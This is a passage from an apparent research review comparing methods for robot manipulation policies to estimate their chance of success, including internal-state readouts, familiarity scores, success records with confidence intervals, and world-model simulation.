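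Using the highest window average raised the AUROC on LIBERO-10 from 0.468 to 0.699. Tang and colleagues then adjusted the weight given to jerky movements and to each dimension, which raised it to 0.838. The dimensions with the most weight included the gripper and, in several suites, vertical movement, which fits the idea that robots often fail while grasping or lifting. However, the score covers the whole attempt, so it can't help an owner who has to decide before the robot moves, and it may include uncertainty that arose only after the robot had failed.

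These results answer part of the objection by showing that action probabilities contain information about success. Extracting that information, however, requires learning from recorded outcomes. Tang and colleagues tuned their weights on attempts labelled as successes or failures. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also found action probabilities competitive with other signals after fitting them to outcomes. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small network on the uncertainty of each token to decide at each step whether the robot should ask a person for help.

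### Signs of success in the policy's inner state

Before a VLA computes its action probabilities, it turns the image and the instruction into thousands of internal numbers. These might indicate that the gripper is empty even when the VLA assigns a high probability to its next movement. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that learns from these numbers.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, tested whether a policy's internal numbers contain this information. They collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts in LIBERO and fitted a linear readout, which multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The readout had to predict a value that stayed at 0 throughout a failed attempt and rose towards 1 as a successful attempt neared its end.

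Such a readout could score well just by detecting how easy the task was or how much time had passed. The researchers therefore compared pairs of moments from the same task and the same time step. For π0.5, a widely used VLA, the readout put about 92% of the pairs in the right order. Some pairs could have matched a quick success against a slow one, so this figure doesn't measure only how often the readout told successes from failures.

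The readout explained 74% of the variation in the target when it used π0.5's internal numbers, and almost as much when it used those of two image-recognition networks that do not control robots (69% with DINOv2 and 67% with CLIP). Much of the relevant information must therefore be visible in the camera image. This weakens the argument that a robot should report on itself because it has information that outsiders lack. An observer with the same camera and a record of past outcomes might predict the robot's success nearly as well.

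### Counting familiar states

VLAConf, Huang and colleagues' method, uses the inner state to estimate how closely the present situation resembles past successes. This is useful partly because many newer policies, including π0.5, have no token probabilities to average. They generate continuous movements with a technique called flow matching instead of choosing among bins.

The method requires a count of how often the robot has been in a similar state during successful demonstrations. Counting exact matches would be useless because no two camera images are identical, so Huang and colleagues estimate the count indirectly with a coin-flip network. They give each moment in the demonstrations its own list of 64 random coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, and train a small network to predict the list from the policy's internal state at that moment.

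The flips follow no rule, so the network can only memorize them. If a state occurs once, the network can reproduce its list exactly, and the average square of its outputs is 1. If the same state occurs many times, each time with a different list, the best prediction is the average of those lists. The +1s and −1s then largely cancel out, and for a state that occurs n times:

expected average square = 1 / n

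A state that occurs 4 times in the demonstrations scores 0.25, and one that occurs 100 times scores 0.01, so a low score means a familiar state. Similar states produce similar outputs, so the score roughly reflects how many demonstrated moments resemble the current one. The formula doesn't guarantee a high score for a state unlike any in the demonstrations, so the method depends on the network producing one.

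The coin-flip network also takes the time step into account, because an open gripper is normal while the robot is reaching for the vase but a bad sign when the robot should be carrying it. Removing the time step worsened the mid-attempt Brier score from 0.107 to 0.166 for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA.

A familiarity score is not yet a probability. VLAConf combines the scores so far, by taking either their average or their maximum, and applies Platt scaling to the result u:

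probability = 1 / (1 + e^(αu − β))

Here α can't be negative, so a less familiar attempt never gets a higher chance of success. In the main comparison on π0.5, Huang and colleagues fitted these two parameters on 50 attempts with known outcomes from each suite and tested them on the other 450. The coin-flip network itself was trained only on successes. This is practical because developers already have successful demonstrations from training the policy, whereas failures can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

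The method assumes that familiar situations are more likely to end well. This is plausible for a policy that learned by imitation, but the estimate can still be too low or too high. A vase may look unfamiliar only because of its bright orange color, yet be easy to lift. Another may look like every vase in the demonstrations but have a slippery glaze that doesn't show on camera.

### What familiarity predicts, and when

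The table adds Brier scores and a third method to the earlier comparison between VLAConf and a robot that always reports its average success rate. The results are for π0.5 halfway through its attempts, averaged over three suites:

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

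Logistic regression is a simpler method that learns a weight for each internal number directly from the labelled attempts. It was nearly as good as VLAConf on the Brier score but much worse at ranking failures below successes.

Halfway through an attempt is late for an owner who has to decide whether to allow the task. The test is also slightly generous, because Huang and colleagues defined the halfway point of a successful attempt by when it succeeded, which the robot couldn't have known at that point. If a success takes 100 steps and a failed attempt runs for 300, the method judges the success at step 50 and the failure at step 150, when more may have gone wrong.

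Before the first movement, VLAConf loses almost all of its advantage, and on ordinary requests its estimate adds hardly anything to the robot's average success rate. Its Brier score averaged 0.161 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.082 for π0.5. A robot that always reported its success rate for the suite would have scored about 0.163 and 0.079. The starting scenes in these suites closely resemble the demonstrations, so a familiarity score may have had little to detect. It could be more useful in a truly strange scene.

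VLAConf was faster than averaging over rephrasings, taking 65 milliseconds per estimate instead of 713. The two methods had similar ECE before the first movement (0.034 for VLAConf and 0.036 for averaging).

Huang and colleagues also tested altered versions of LIBERO, with changes to the objects, their positions, the lighting, the camera or the task itself. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was about 50% on one set of changes and 34% on the other. VLAConf's Brier scores during these attempts were excellent, at 0.045 and 0.033. But the researchers refitted the two Platt parameters for each altered suite, using labelled attempts from that suite, so the robot had a short track record under the new conditions before it gave any estimates. An owner who moves the lamp and asks for the vase an hour later would have no labelled attempts to use for refitting.

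Results on a physical robot arm were weaker. The arm put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. VLAConf's Brier scores on these tasks were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Always reporting each task's final success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. These differences are uncertain with only about 50 attempts per task, and nobody knows the final success rate in advance. But on the towel task, reporting 50% every time, which requires no information, would also have scored better than VLAConf.

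An estimate can be useful even if its exact value is wrong, provided it identifies the attempts that need help. In a simulated experiment with 300 attempts, Huang and colleagues let π0.5 briefly hand control to a more capable policy when its confidence was low. π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of attempts without help and in 94.7%, or 18 more attempts, with help in the 10% that VLAConf rated riskiest. Helping in a random 9% of attempts raised the success rate only to 89.7%.

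More help did not always lead to more success, possibly because switching control can disrupt an attempt that was going well. The success rate was 92.0% when the robot received help in 30% of attempts and 92.3% when it received help in all of them. The researchers also chose which attempts should have received help after the fact, by ranking complete recordings by their highest risk. A real robot would have to use a threshold chosen beforehand and apply it before the attempt was over.

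### Retraining the policy to lower its confidence when it fails

VLAConf adds a separate estimator without changing the policy. Godwin's CalVLA changes the policy so that its action probabilities better predict the outcome.

The training data consist of pairs of moments from the same task, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt, at about the same fraction of the way through. For each pair, the training penalizes the policy unless its confidence in the successful attempt is higher by at least 0.2:

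penalty = [max(0, 0.2 − confidence in success + confidence in failure)]²

If the policy's confidence is 0.8 at the successful moment and 0.7 at the failed one, the penalty is 0.1², or 0.01. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, the penalty is zero. Godwin used 11,378 such pairs to train a small set of additional weights in OpenVLA and tested the result on 100 starting arrangements from LIBERO-10.

The AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.74, averaged over estimates made after 130 and 260 steps. The first figure used the least certain of the seven dimensions and the second used their average, but this explains little of the gain, because the AUROC still rose to 0.73 when both used the least certain dimension.

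Changing the action probabilities can also change the robot's actions. The original policy succeeded in 58 of the 100 test arrangements. Three retrained versions succeeded in 58, 54 and 53, for an average of 55%. With so few arrangements, this drop of three percentage points could be chance. If it is real, the retraining gives the owner better warnings but makes the robot slightly worse at its task. One possible reason is that failed attempts often begin with good movements, and the training may discourage these along with the mistake, but Godwin did not test this explanation.

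The owner may not have to accept this trade. Godwin also fitted a linear readout to the internal numbers of the original policy, much as Zhang and colleagues did. The readout reached an AUROC of 0.64 and left the policy's success rate at 58%. The 95% interval for CalVLA's advantage over it runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the two could be equally good. CalVLA added more than 8 million parameters, while the readout had only 4,097 and is much easier to replace if it turns out to be wrong.

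CalVLA's output is also not strictly a success estimate, because the model is trained only on which of two attempts should have the higher confidence. Godwin did not test calibration. A robot could use the score to warn its owner that an attempt looks worse than most, but the score would need a further step, such as Platt scaling, before the robot could report an "80%" chance of success.

### Asking a vision-language model for the number

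A simpler idea is to show a general vision-language model the robot's camera image and ask how likely the robot is to succeed. Unlike a VLA, this model can answer questions, and it has general knowledge about vases, lamps and shelves that is missing from robot demonstrations.

The evidence is mostly indirect. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) asked commercial and open-source models to state their confidence in their own answers about images and text, and found persistent miscalibration. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) had models state their confidence while acting as agents in an open-ended environment. Prompting strategies helped all the models, but calibration still varied considerably between them. In both studies the models assessed their own answers or actions, whereas in a household robot the model would be assessing a policy it doesn't control.

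These models struggle to judge another system's attempt even after it ends. Navasardyan and colleagues analysed the mistakes of models that graded finished attempts and found that the models tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous. Before an attempt begins, there is no evidence of the outcome, so the same bias could produce overconfident estimates. Models that developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the original models.

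A general model also lacks information about the particular robot. It may correctly predict that a person can easily take a cup out of a box, but that is little evidence of what a policy can do. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several general-purpose policies on tasks that require physical reasoning. The policies succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts when something covered or partly hid the object, and in none when the object was inside a container. A model that based its estimates on human ability would greatly overestimate the policies' chance of success on these tasks.

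Training the model on the robot's own attempts can supply the missing information. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) collects successful and failed rollouts from a policy and trains a vision-language model to output the probability of eventual success at each moment. The probability is meant as a reward signal for improving policies, but an owner could use the same kind of number. But a success probability is specific to one policy. If the manufacturer sends out an update that makes the robot better at grasping vases, the model will keep predicting failures that no longer happen until someone trains it on new attempts.

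## The case for relying on recorded attempts

Suppose a robot has tried to put a vase on a shelf 50 times and succeeded 40 times. Its owner can use that record without knowing anything about the robot's planner or action probabilities. If the robot's model overestimates how well it can grip glazed vases, its success estimate will be too high, but the record will still include the 10 failures. An owner can use the same kind of record for any policy, including a commercial one whose inner state only the manufacturer can read.

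Outsiders can also check a record. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on a robot arm that moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The operator didn't know which policy was running. Anyone can replay the attempts online, with synchronized video and sensor readings, and look for failures that the published count missed.

An owner with access to a robot's attempts can re-score them by a different standard of success, which can't be done with a stated probability. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,118 attempts by seven policies at 12 tabletop tasks in *Rollout then Recycle*. An operator labelled each attempt as a success, a success with a poor finish, or a failure. The policies folded a tea towel cleanly in 69 of 300 attempts, or 23%. An owner who doesn't mind a crooked fold can add the 39 poor finishes and get 36%.

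Few developers publish this much detail. Selvaraj and colleagues cite a comparison of eight other real-world benchmarks, none of which had released its attempts as a labelled dataset. One of the eight, *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), lists every outcome and links to videos, but it has at most five attempts per task in each setting.

A record can also show how a robot fails. Sheidlower and colleagues described a typical failure for each task in their user study. One robot failed to grasp a pot and pushed it towards the edge of the stove. Another grasped a can of soup, then stopped before putting it in the refrigerator. Both had succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts, but an owner would have more reason to supervise the robot at the stove.

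Arkhangelskiy found similar differences between whole policies. The policy ACT lost 5.7% of items outside the workspace but never triggered a safety stop. SmolVLA lost slightly fewer items (4.9%), but 12.2% of its runs ended in a safety stop. All four policies most often fell short by running out of time, which would not break a fragile object such as a vase.

A record still depends on the people who keep it. In the dataset from Selvaraj and colleagues, each label is one operator's judgement, and some objects wore down during testing. Nobody recorded where the objects started, so an owner can't use the dataset to check whether a robot fails more often when the object is at the back of the table. A manufacturer could also publish results only for the tasks its robot does best. Like a learned estimator, a record can go out of date when the manufacturer updates the policy.

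### How much a short record can show

A confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that are compatible with a record. For the earlier example of 4 successes in 5 attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate p at which a robot would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.28

The upper end is the rate at which it would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time:

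1 − p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

| Record | 95% interval | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% | 71 |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% | 24 |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% | 7 |

Each row has ten times as many attempts as the one before, but its interval is only about three times narrower, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. An owner who wants a success rate of at least 70% can be confident of it after 400 successes in 500 attempts, but not after 40 in 50.

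A robot with a perfect record can still fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 83%. At that rate, a robot that moved a vase once a day would fail about once every six days.

*Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian alternative that treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing, then updates on the results. After s successes in n attempts, the mean of the updated distribution is (s + 1) / (n + 2). For 4 successes in 5 attempts, this gives 71%, with a 95% range of 36% to 96%. A robot that reported 71% instead of 80% would be accounting for how few attempts it had made.

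Most published records are short. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on real robots from 2023 to 2025 and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 attempts per condition. None reported confidence intervals. The exception he found was a Toyota Research Institute study, which made 50 real attempts per condition. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recounts that study's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

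Papers are starting to report uncertainty intervals with their success rates. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) gives one for every result based on 30 attempts. The intervals are still wide. For example, 20 successes in 30 attempts give a range of 49% to 81%.

Comparing two records takes even more attempts. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts per policy. An owner would likewise need many attempts with both cups and towels to learn whether the robot is better with cups.

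Researchers can run fewer attempts by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference is clear. *Physical AI* reports that one such test needed up to 32% fewer attempts. Grading partial progress can save more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a difference that took 80 attempts to establish from successes and failures alone, but only 18 with graded scores. These methods help developers choose the better policy. They are less useful to the vase's owner, who benefits little from partial progress towards the shelf.

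Recording more attempts reduces only random error. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, GR00T, a policy from NVIDIA, completed 57.8% of its work when the camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the workspace, and 35.6% when they were on opposite sides. A thousand attempts in the first arrangement would have given a precise number that was wrong for the second. In a simulated benchmark from the company X Square Robot, the best policy's success rate fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones (*X2Real Technical Report*, 2026). A home is likely to differ from the manufacturer's laboratory in many ways at once.

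### Choosing a task to stand in for the new one

A new task has no record, so someone has to choose a similar task and use its record instead. One method compares language embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the method picks the recorded task whose description has the embedding closest to that of the new task's description.

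Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* that embeddings gave too much weight to nouns and too little to verbs. Shelving a vase might therefore be rated as more similar to washing a vase than to shelving a bottle, even though the robot shelves vases and bottles with much the same movements. The researchers corrected for this by computing a separate embedding for the verb and giving it most of the weight.

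Another method is to ask a language model which task is most similar. The model may correctly rate a vase as more fragile than a bottle, but it has no data on how this robot handles either.

Sheidlower and colleagues tested both methods and found human coders more consistent. Three members of their laboratory, who didn't know what the study was about, each matched every one of the 16 tasks to the task most similar to it. They judged similarity by the skills the robot needed, using task descriptions and videos of successes and failures. They resolved disagreements through discussion. However, coders can agree that two tasks are similar even if success at one doesn't predict success at the other.

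The paper's appendix contains enough data to check this. The robots could not estimate their own success, so the researchers presented each requested task's real success rate to participants as the robot's estimate. Each task's real rate can therefore be compared with that of its stand-in. The table shows this comparison, which is not in the paper. The coders often chose two tasks as each other's stand-ins, so the 16 pairings contain only 10 different pairs.

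| Tasks and success rates | Gap in points | Times counted | Same policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups (40%), lift pan lid (80%) | 40 | 1 | No |
| Put away soup (80%), put away bottle (20%) | 60 | 2 | Yes |
| Close oven door (80%), make toast (20%) | 60 | 2 | No |
| Remove battery (70%), lift pan lid (80%) | 10 | 2 | No |
| Move salt (75%), put carrot on plate (40%) | 35 | 2 | Yes |
| Lift orange (80%), remove battery (70%) | 10 | 1 | No |
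| Put eggplant in pot (70%), put away coke (60%) | 10 | 2 | No |
| Banana to sink (80%), banana to stove (80%) | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Pot to sink (80%), banana to sink (80%) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Wipe board (100%), make toast (20%) | 80 | 1 | No |

Across the 16 pairings, the stand-in's success rate differed from the requested task's rate by an average of 30 percentage points. Ignoring similarity and always guessing 66%, the mean of all 16 tasks, would have missed by an average of only 19 points, or 20 if each task is left out of the mean used to predict it. The correlation between the two rates was about −0.5, so tasks with higher success rates tended to have stand-ins with lower ones.

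With only 5 to 12 attempts per task, the records are too short to show that similar tasks are useless as a guide. If a robot had a true success rate of 66% on both tasks in a pair and tried each one 5 times, the two records would still differ by 23 percentage points on average. With 10 attempts each, they would differ by 17. A chi-squared test also doesn't rule out that all 16 tasks had the same true success rate (p ≈ 0.13).

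A few results also have a large influence. Making toast and putting away the bottle each succeeded once in 5 attempts, and the five pairings that include either task account for 320 of the 480 points. The negative correlation depends heavily on these pairings too.

Nine of the 16 pairings compare different policies, often on different robots. An owner would normally see a record from their own robot, which should be a better guide. But the seven pairings that share a policy still have an average gap of 27 points, compared with 32 for the others.

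*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), the evaluation that produced Selvaraj and colleagues' dataset, allows a better test because it has about 30 attempts for each policy and task. Two of its tasks, putting a carton of eye drops in a basket and putting it on a shelf, are almost the same. The policy π0.5 succeeded 67% of the time with the basket and 70% with the shelf, while ACT succeeded 63% of the time with the basket and never with the shelf.

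Across the seven policies, the average gap between the two tasks was 22 points. Predicting each rate from the policy's average on its 11 other tasks would have missed by 27 points, so the similar task was a slightly better guide here. With records of this length, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points. The comparison doesn't test performance on novel tasks, because the researchers trained each policy separately on 50 demonstrations of each task. ACT couldn't put the eye drops on the shelf even after that training.

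### Which differences matter to a robot

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) examined how success changes with the request and the scene. They tested five policies on 120 simulated tasks involving picking up and placing household objects. The policies were trained on data from real robots, not on the simulated tasks.

Each task came with a vague, a default and a specific instruction. For a vase, these might be "tidy this up", "put the vase on the shelf" and "put the blue vase on the top shelf next to the books". π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts with the default wording and 15.3% with the vague wording. *ARC* (2026) lists a success rate of 28.1% with specific instructions, so the extra detail made almost no difference. A manufacturer that tested its robot with clear instructions could therefore publish almost twice the success rate an owner would get from casual requests.

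Newer policies do much better on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 57.1% of attempts with the default wording, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). But wording still affects recent robot policies. *Atomic-WAM* (2026) reports that vague instructions lowered one policy's success rate by 16.2 points. The paper's own policy, which reasons explicitly about each motion, dropped by 8.0 points.

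Success also generally fell as tasks got longer, but π0.5 succeeded in about 20% of attempts at seven-step tasks and in none at slightly shorter or longer ones. Most of the seven-step attempts were at a single task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, which repeats one easy movement. Tasks with the same number of steps can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so a robot's record of putting away seven blocks is little help in predicting whether it can follow a seven-step recipe.

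Yang and colleagues also varied the scene in two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. The table shows π0.5's success rates.

| Change to the scene | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lighting (color, shadows or brightness) | 90% to 100% |
| Background or table texture | 85% to 88% |
| Objects placed at random within 10 or 20 cm | 95% |
| Objects placed at random within 30 cm | 62.5% |
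| External camera moved | 85% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% |

For π0.5, having the wrist camera knocked out of position mattered far more than working in a kitchen at dusk. A person might think the dusk made the setting very different and not notice the camera. Human coders who judge similarity by appearance could make the same mistake. These results come from easy tasks in simulation, and other policies had different weaknesses. π0, an older policy, never succeeded when the scene had strong shadows.

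### Predicting untested tasks from many records

Yang and colleagues ran each task only 10 times per policy. They note that this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way for a task with a success rate near 50%, and they recommend at least 100 attempts before drawing conclusions about a single task. For 120 tasks, that would be 12,000 attempts. At 90 seconds each, the time allowed in *VLA-REPLICA*, they would take a real robot 300 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene.

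It isn't feasible to test every policy on every task, so Anwar and colleagues developed a way to choose the most informative tests. They trained a small neural network to predict the results of each policy on each task, using embeddings of the task descriptions. They ran the network ten times with different parts randomly switched off. If the ten predictions for a task disagree, testing that task should be especially informative. The method selects a test by weighing this benefit against the effort of setting up a new task, then runs the test three times and retrains the network on the results.

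The researchers simulated this process with existing results, including 81 tasks from one robot study and 29 from another. Their method estimated average performance with less testing effort than choosing tests at random, but it was only slightly better at predicting the full range of outcomes. Task descriptions improved the predictions, most clearly when the tasks differed mainly in which object the robot had to handle. This suggests that records of a robot handling bottles could help an owner predict how well it will handle vases.

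However, descriptions did not capture everything that made tasks alike. Embeddings fitted to all the results in advance predicted performance better than descriptions did, but no one could have those results for a novel task. Anwar and colleagues suggest that an image of the starting scene might supply some of the missing information, since a description such as "put the vase on the shelf" leaves out the lamp in front of it.

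When the network had few results to learn from, its predictions stayed close to the overall average, which is a sensible default given how badly single stand-ins did in the 16 pairings. As more results came in, its predictions for individual tasks moved away from the average and towards the true values. But these predictions are success estimates rather than a track record, so someone would have to test their calibration before an owner could rely on them.

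## The case for simulated attempts before the real one

A robot that has never shelved a vase can attempt it many times in simulation, where dropping the vase does no damage. Its owner doesn't need a record from a similar task, and nobody has to interpret the policy's internal state. In each attempt, the policy receives images of the vase, the lamp and the shelf, outputs movements, and succeeds or fails.

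Physics simulators, which compute how objects move from properties such as shape and friction, already allow simulated attempts, but someone has to build each scene. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) made 3D models of about 120 objects, scanned the robot's surroundings and aligned the virtual robot with the real one by hand. FaMSeC's developers likewise had to write a model for its truck simulations. A learned video model can instead start from a photograph of the owner's living room.

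### From a photograph to a percentage

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, described an early version of the procedure. For the vase, it would work like this:

1. The robot photographs the scene with its cameras.
2. The policy takes the images and the instruction and chooses its next movements.
3. The video model generates what the cameras would show after those movements. The policy receives the generated images and chooses again, until the attempt ends.
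4. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the vase reached the shelf.
5. The robot repeats the attempt from the same photograph and reports the share of successes.

The attempts differ because the video model starts each video from random noise, and many policies also choose their movements partly at random.

Suppose the vase reaches the shelf in 16 of 20 simulated attempts, so the robot reports an 80% chance of success. This number has two sources of error. One is sampling: with only 20 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. The other is the simulator itself. Suppose the real chance is 60%, but the video model turns half of the failures into successes by showing the vase rising with a gripper that missed it:

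simulated success rate = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Running more attempts would reduce only the sampling error. It wouldn't correct the simulator, or any mistakes by whoever judges the videos.

### Gemini robots inside a video model

The broadest test on real robots comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given sequence of movements. They checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

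The test under familiar conditions used 80 combinations of scenes and instructions. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each version of the policy acted inside the generated video for 8 seconds, and people judged the result. The simulated success rates ranked the versions in nearly the right order but were lower than the real rates, so a robot that reported them to its owner would have understated its chance of success.

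The researchers then used an image editor to add a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup, to the scenes. They recreated the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For the best version of the policy, the simulation correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate the least, the cloth more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though it rests on only this handful of conditions.

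They also compared five versions of the policy under each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for changes in background and distractions. The hardest case was new objects, which is the case the vase's owner is asking about. Every version did badly with them, so there was little difference between versions to predict.

The videos can also show why an attempt might fail. When the researchers asked for a pink brush, the simulated robot reached for a more familiar banana. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers reproduced this unsafe behavior with real props. An owner who saw the laptop video could move the scissors first, but a percentage alone wouldn't show that they were the problem.

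Whether a robot can shelve a vase depends largely on contact, which the videos showed poorly, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Quevedo and colleagues had found the same pattern, with convincing arm movements but much less convincing contact.

### Teaching a simulator about failure

Robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a video model may have seen a gripper lift thousands of vases and drop very few. To measure the effects of this imbalance, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and executed the altered movements to see which failed. They then had world models predict the outcomes.

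On one set of simulated tasks, a released model gave a success value above 0.5 to 79% of the 484 failures. Its AUROC was 0.497, so it was no better than chance at telling failures from successes. Other models may be less prone to predicting false successes. In *MiraBench* (2026), one model showed a false success for 60% of the altered movements that should have caused failure, while another showed none.

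Xu and colleagues then trained the model on their verified failures and successes. The share of failures with a high success value fell to 30%, and the AUROC rose to 0.743. But the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from about 31%. On a set of longer tasks, it gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but this was not an improvement because it also gave low values to 99% of successes.

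In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model about failure without any videos of failures. They too altered the movements in successful demonstrations, but instead of executing the altered movements, they had the model generate videos of several possible outcomes. The training rewarded videos in which the robot followed the altered movements and the objects behaved plausibly. In one example, the model had shown a cup hanging in the air after the gripper opened, but after the training it showed the cup falling.

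The test of the video model covered six policies, each with 90 real sessions, for a total of 540 attempts. The language model GPT-5 judged the generated videos. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The predictions matched real results much more closely than the robot's own estimates did in most of the tests described earlier, but the video model had an important advantage.

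### Replaying an attempt is easier than predicting one

Tu and colleagues gave their model the first image of each session and the movements the policy had made in the real attempt, so the model was replaying that attempt. An owner deciding whether to allow a task would not have those movements before the robot attempts it.

Recorded movements can also reveal the outcome. If the robot misses the vase, it may go back and reach again, and the recording will include that second reach. In a true forecast, the policy has to react to generated images. If the video model wrongly shows the vase in the gripper, the policy will carry on to the shelf instead of trying again. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *GigaWorld-1* that small errors can build up this way until they change the result. When they let policies act inside several competing video models, the models often overestimated success.

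Replay doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of single attempts either. Lv, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models*, replayed 105 real attempts by seven policies. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 4.8 points, which sounds good. But their published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Really succeeded | Really failed |
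|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 3 | 7 |
| Predicted failure | 6 | 89 |

The model predicted 10 successes and there were 9, but 7 of the 10 predicted successes were failures. Predicting failure every time would have been right in 96 attempts, compared with 92 for the model. An average can look accurate because wrong predictions of success and wrong predictions of failure cancel out, but an owner wants to know whether a particular attempt will succeed.

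Some studies use a conventional simulator as the standard instead of a real robot. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports such a test for eight policies acting inside a video model, and *DreamTrue* (2026) reports one for 240 replayed attempts. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares simulation with reality, using 20 real and 50 simulated attempts by each of 18 policies.

| Work | Did the policy act inside the video? | Compared with | Result |
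|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and Ye | Yes | Real robots | Correlation 0.989 |
| *PlayWorld* | Yes | Real robots | Correlation 0.877 |
| *PrimeSim* | Yes | A simulator | Correlation 0.99, average gap 2.8 points |
| Tu and colleagues | No | Real robots | Correlation 0.983, average gap 2.4 points |
| Lv and colleagues | No | Real robots | Correlation 0.61, average gap 4.8 points |
| *DreamTrue* | No | A simulator | Average gap 7.1 points |

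### Ranking policies and forecasting a request

Most of these correlations compare policies with one another, which helps a developer decide which version to release. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores slightly above the real ones but argues that the simulator is still as useful, because a policy that does much better in simulation will probably do better in reality too. An owner with one robot isn't choosing between policies and needs the estimate itself to be accurate, so that tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time.

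The owner can't just subtract a few points from a simulated estimate, because the errors go in both directions. The Veo predictions were too low, while the world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look too easy. The size of the error can also depend on the policy. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, although its correlation across all eight policies was 0.91.

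Jeon and Ye's correlation of 0.989 is even less like a forecast, because a vision-language model scores each simulated video from 0 to 5 for progress instead of producing a success rate. They use this scale partly so that a policy still gets credit if the video model makes an object vanish halfway through. When they scored only success or failure, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

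They also edited the starting images to show places such as mine tunnels and spacecraft, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard, which comes from ordinary settings. But the correlation would be the same if every policy's score halved in a mine. The result suggests that good policies stay ahead of bad ones in the edited scenes, but it doesn't show how often a robot would succeed in a real mine.

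Even a simulator that correctly predicts every policy's average success rate could mislead the owner. It might give the same chance of success for a vase in the open and a vase behind a lamp, as would a robot that always reports its overall success rate.

Testing for this requires comparing a simulator's predictions for a single policy across situations. Badithela and colleagues used their physics simulator to test a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, replacing the tomato with many other objects. They gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Across objects, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, with each real score averaged over five attempts. A simulator can therefore help predict which objects will be difficult.

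For a second policy, π0, the researchers varied both the object and its starting position. The correlation was 0.59 with four positions, but about −0.05 without the hardest one. The simulations showed that one position was much harder than the others, but not the smaller differences among the other three. They call predicting the real result from one particular starting arrangement "extremely challenging", partly because a robot can succeed once and then fail from what looks like the same arrangement.

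### Correcting the simulator with real attempts

A few real attempts can reveal how far off a simulator is. Badithela and colleagues run some attempts both in reality and in simulation, then use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulations:

corrected estimate = average of the large simulated set + average of (real result − simulated result) in the pairs

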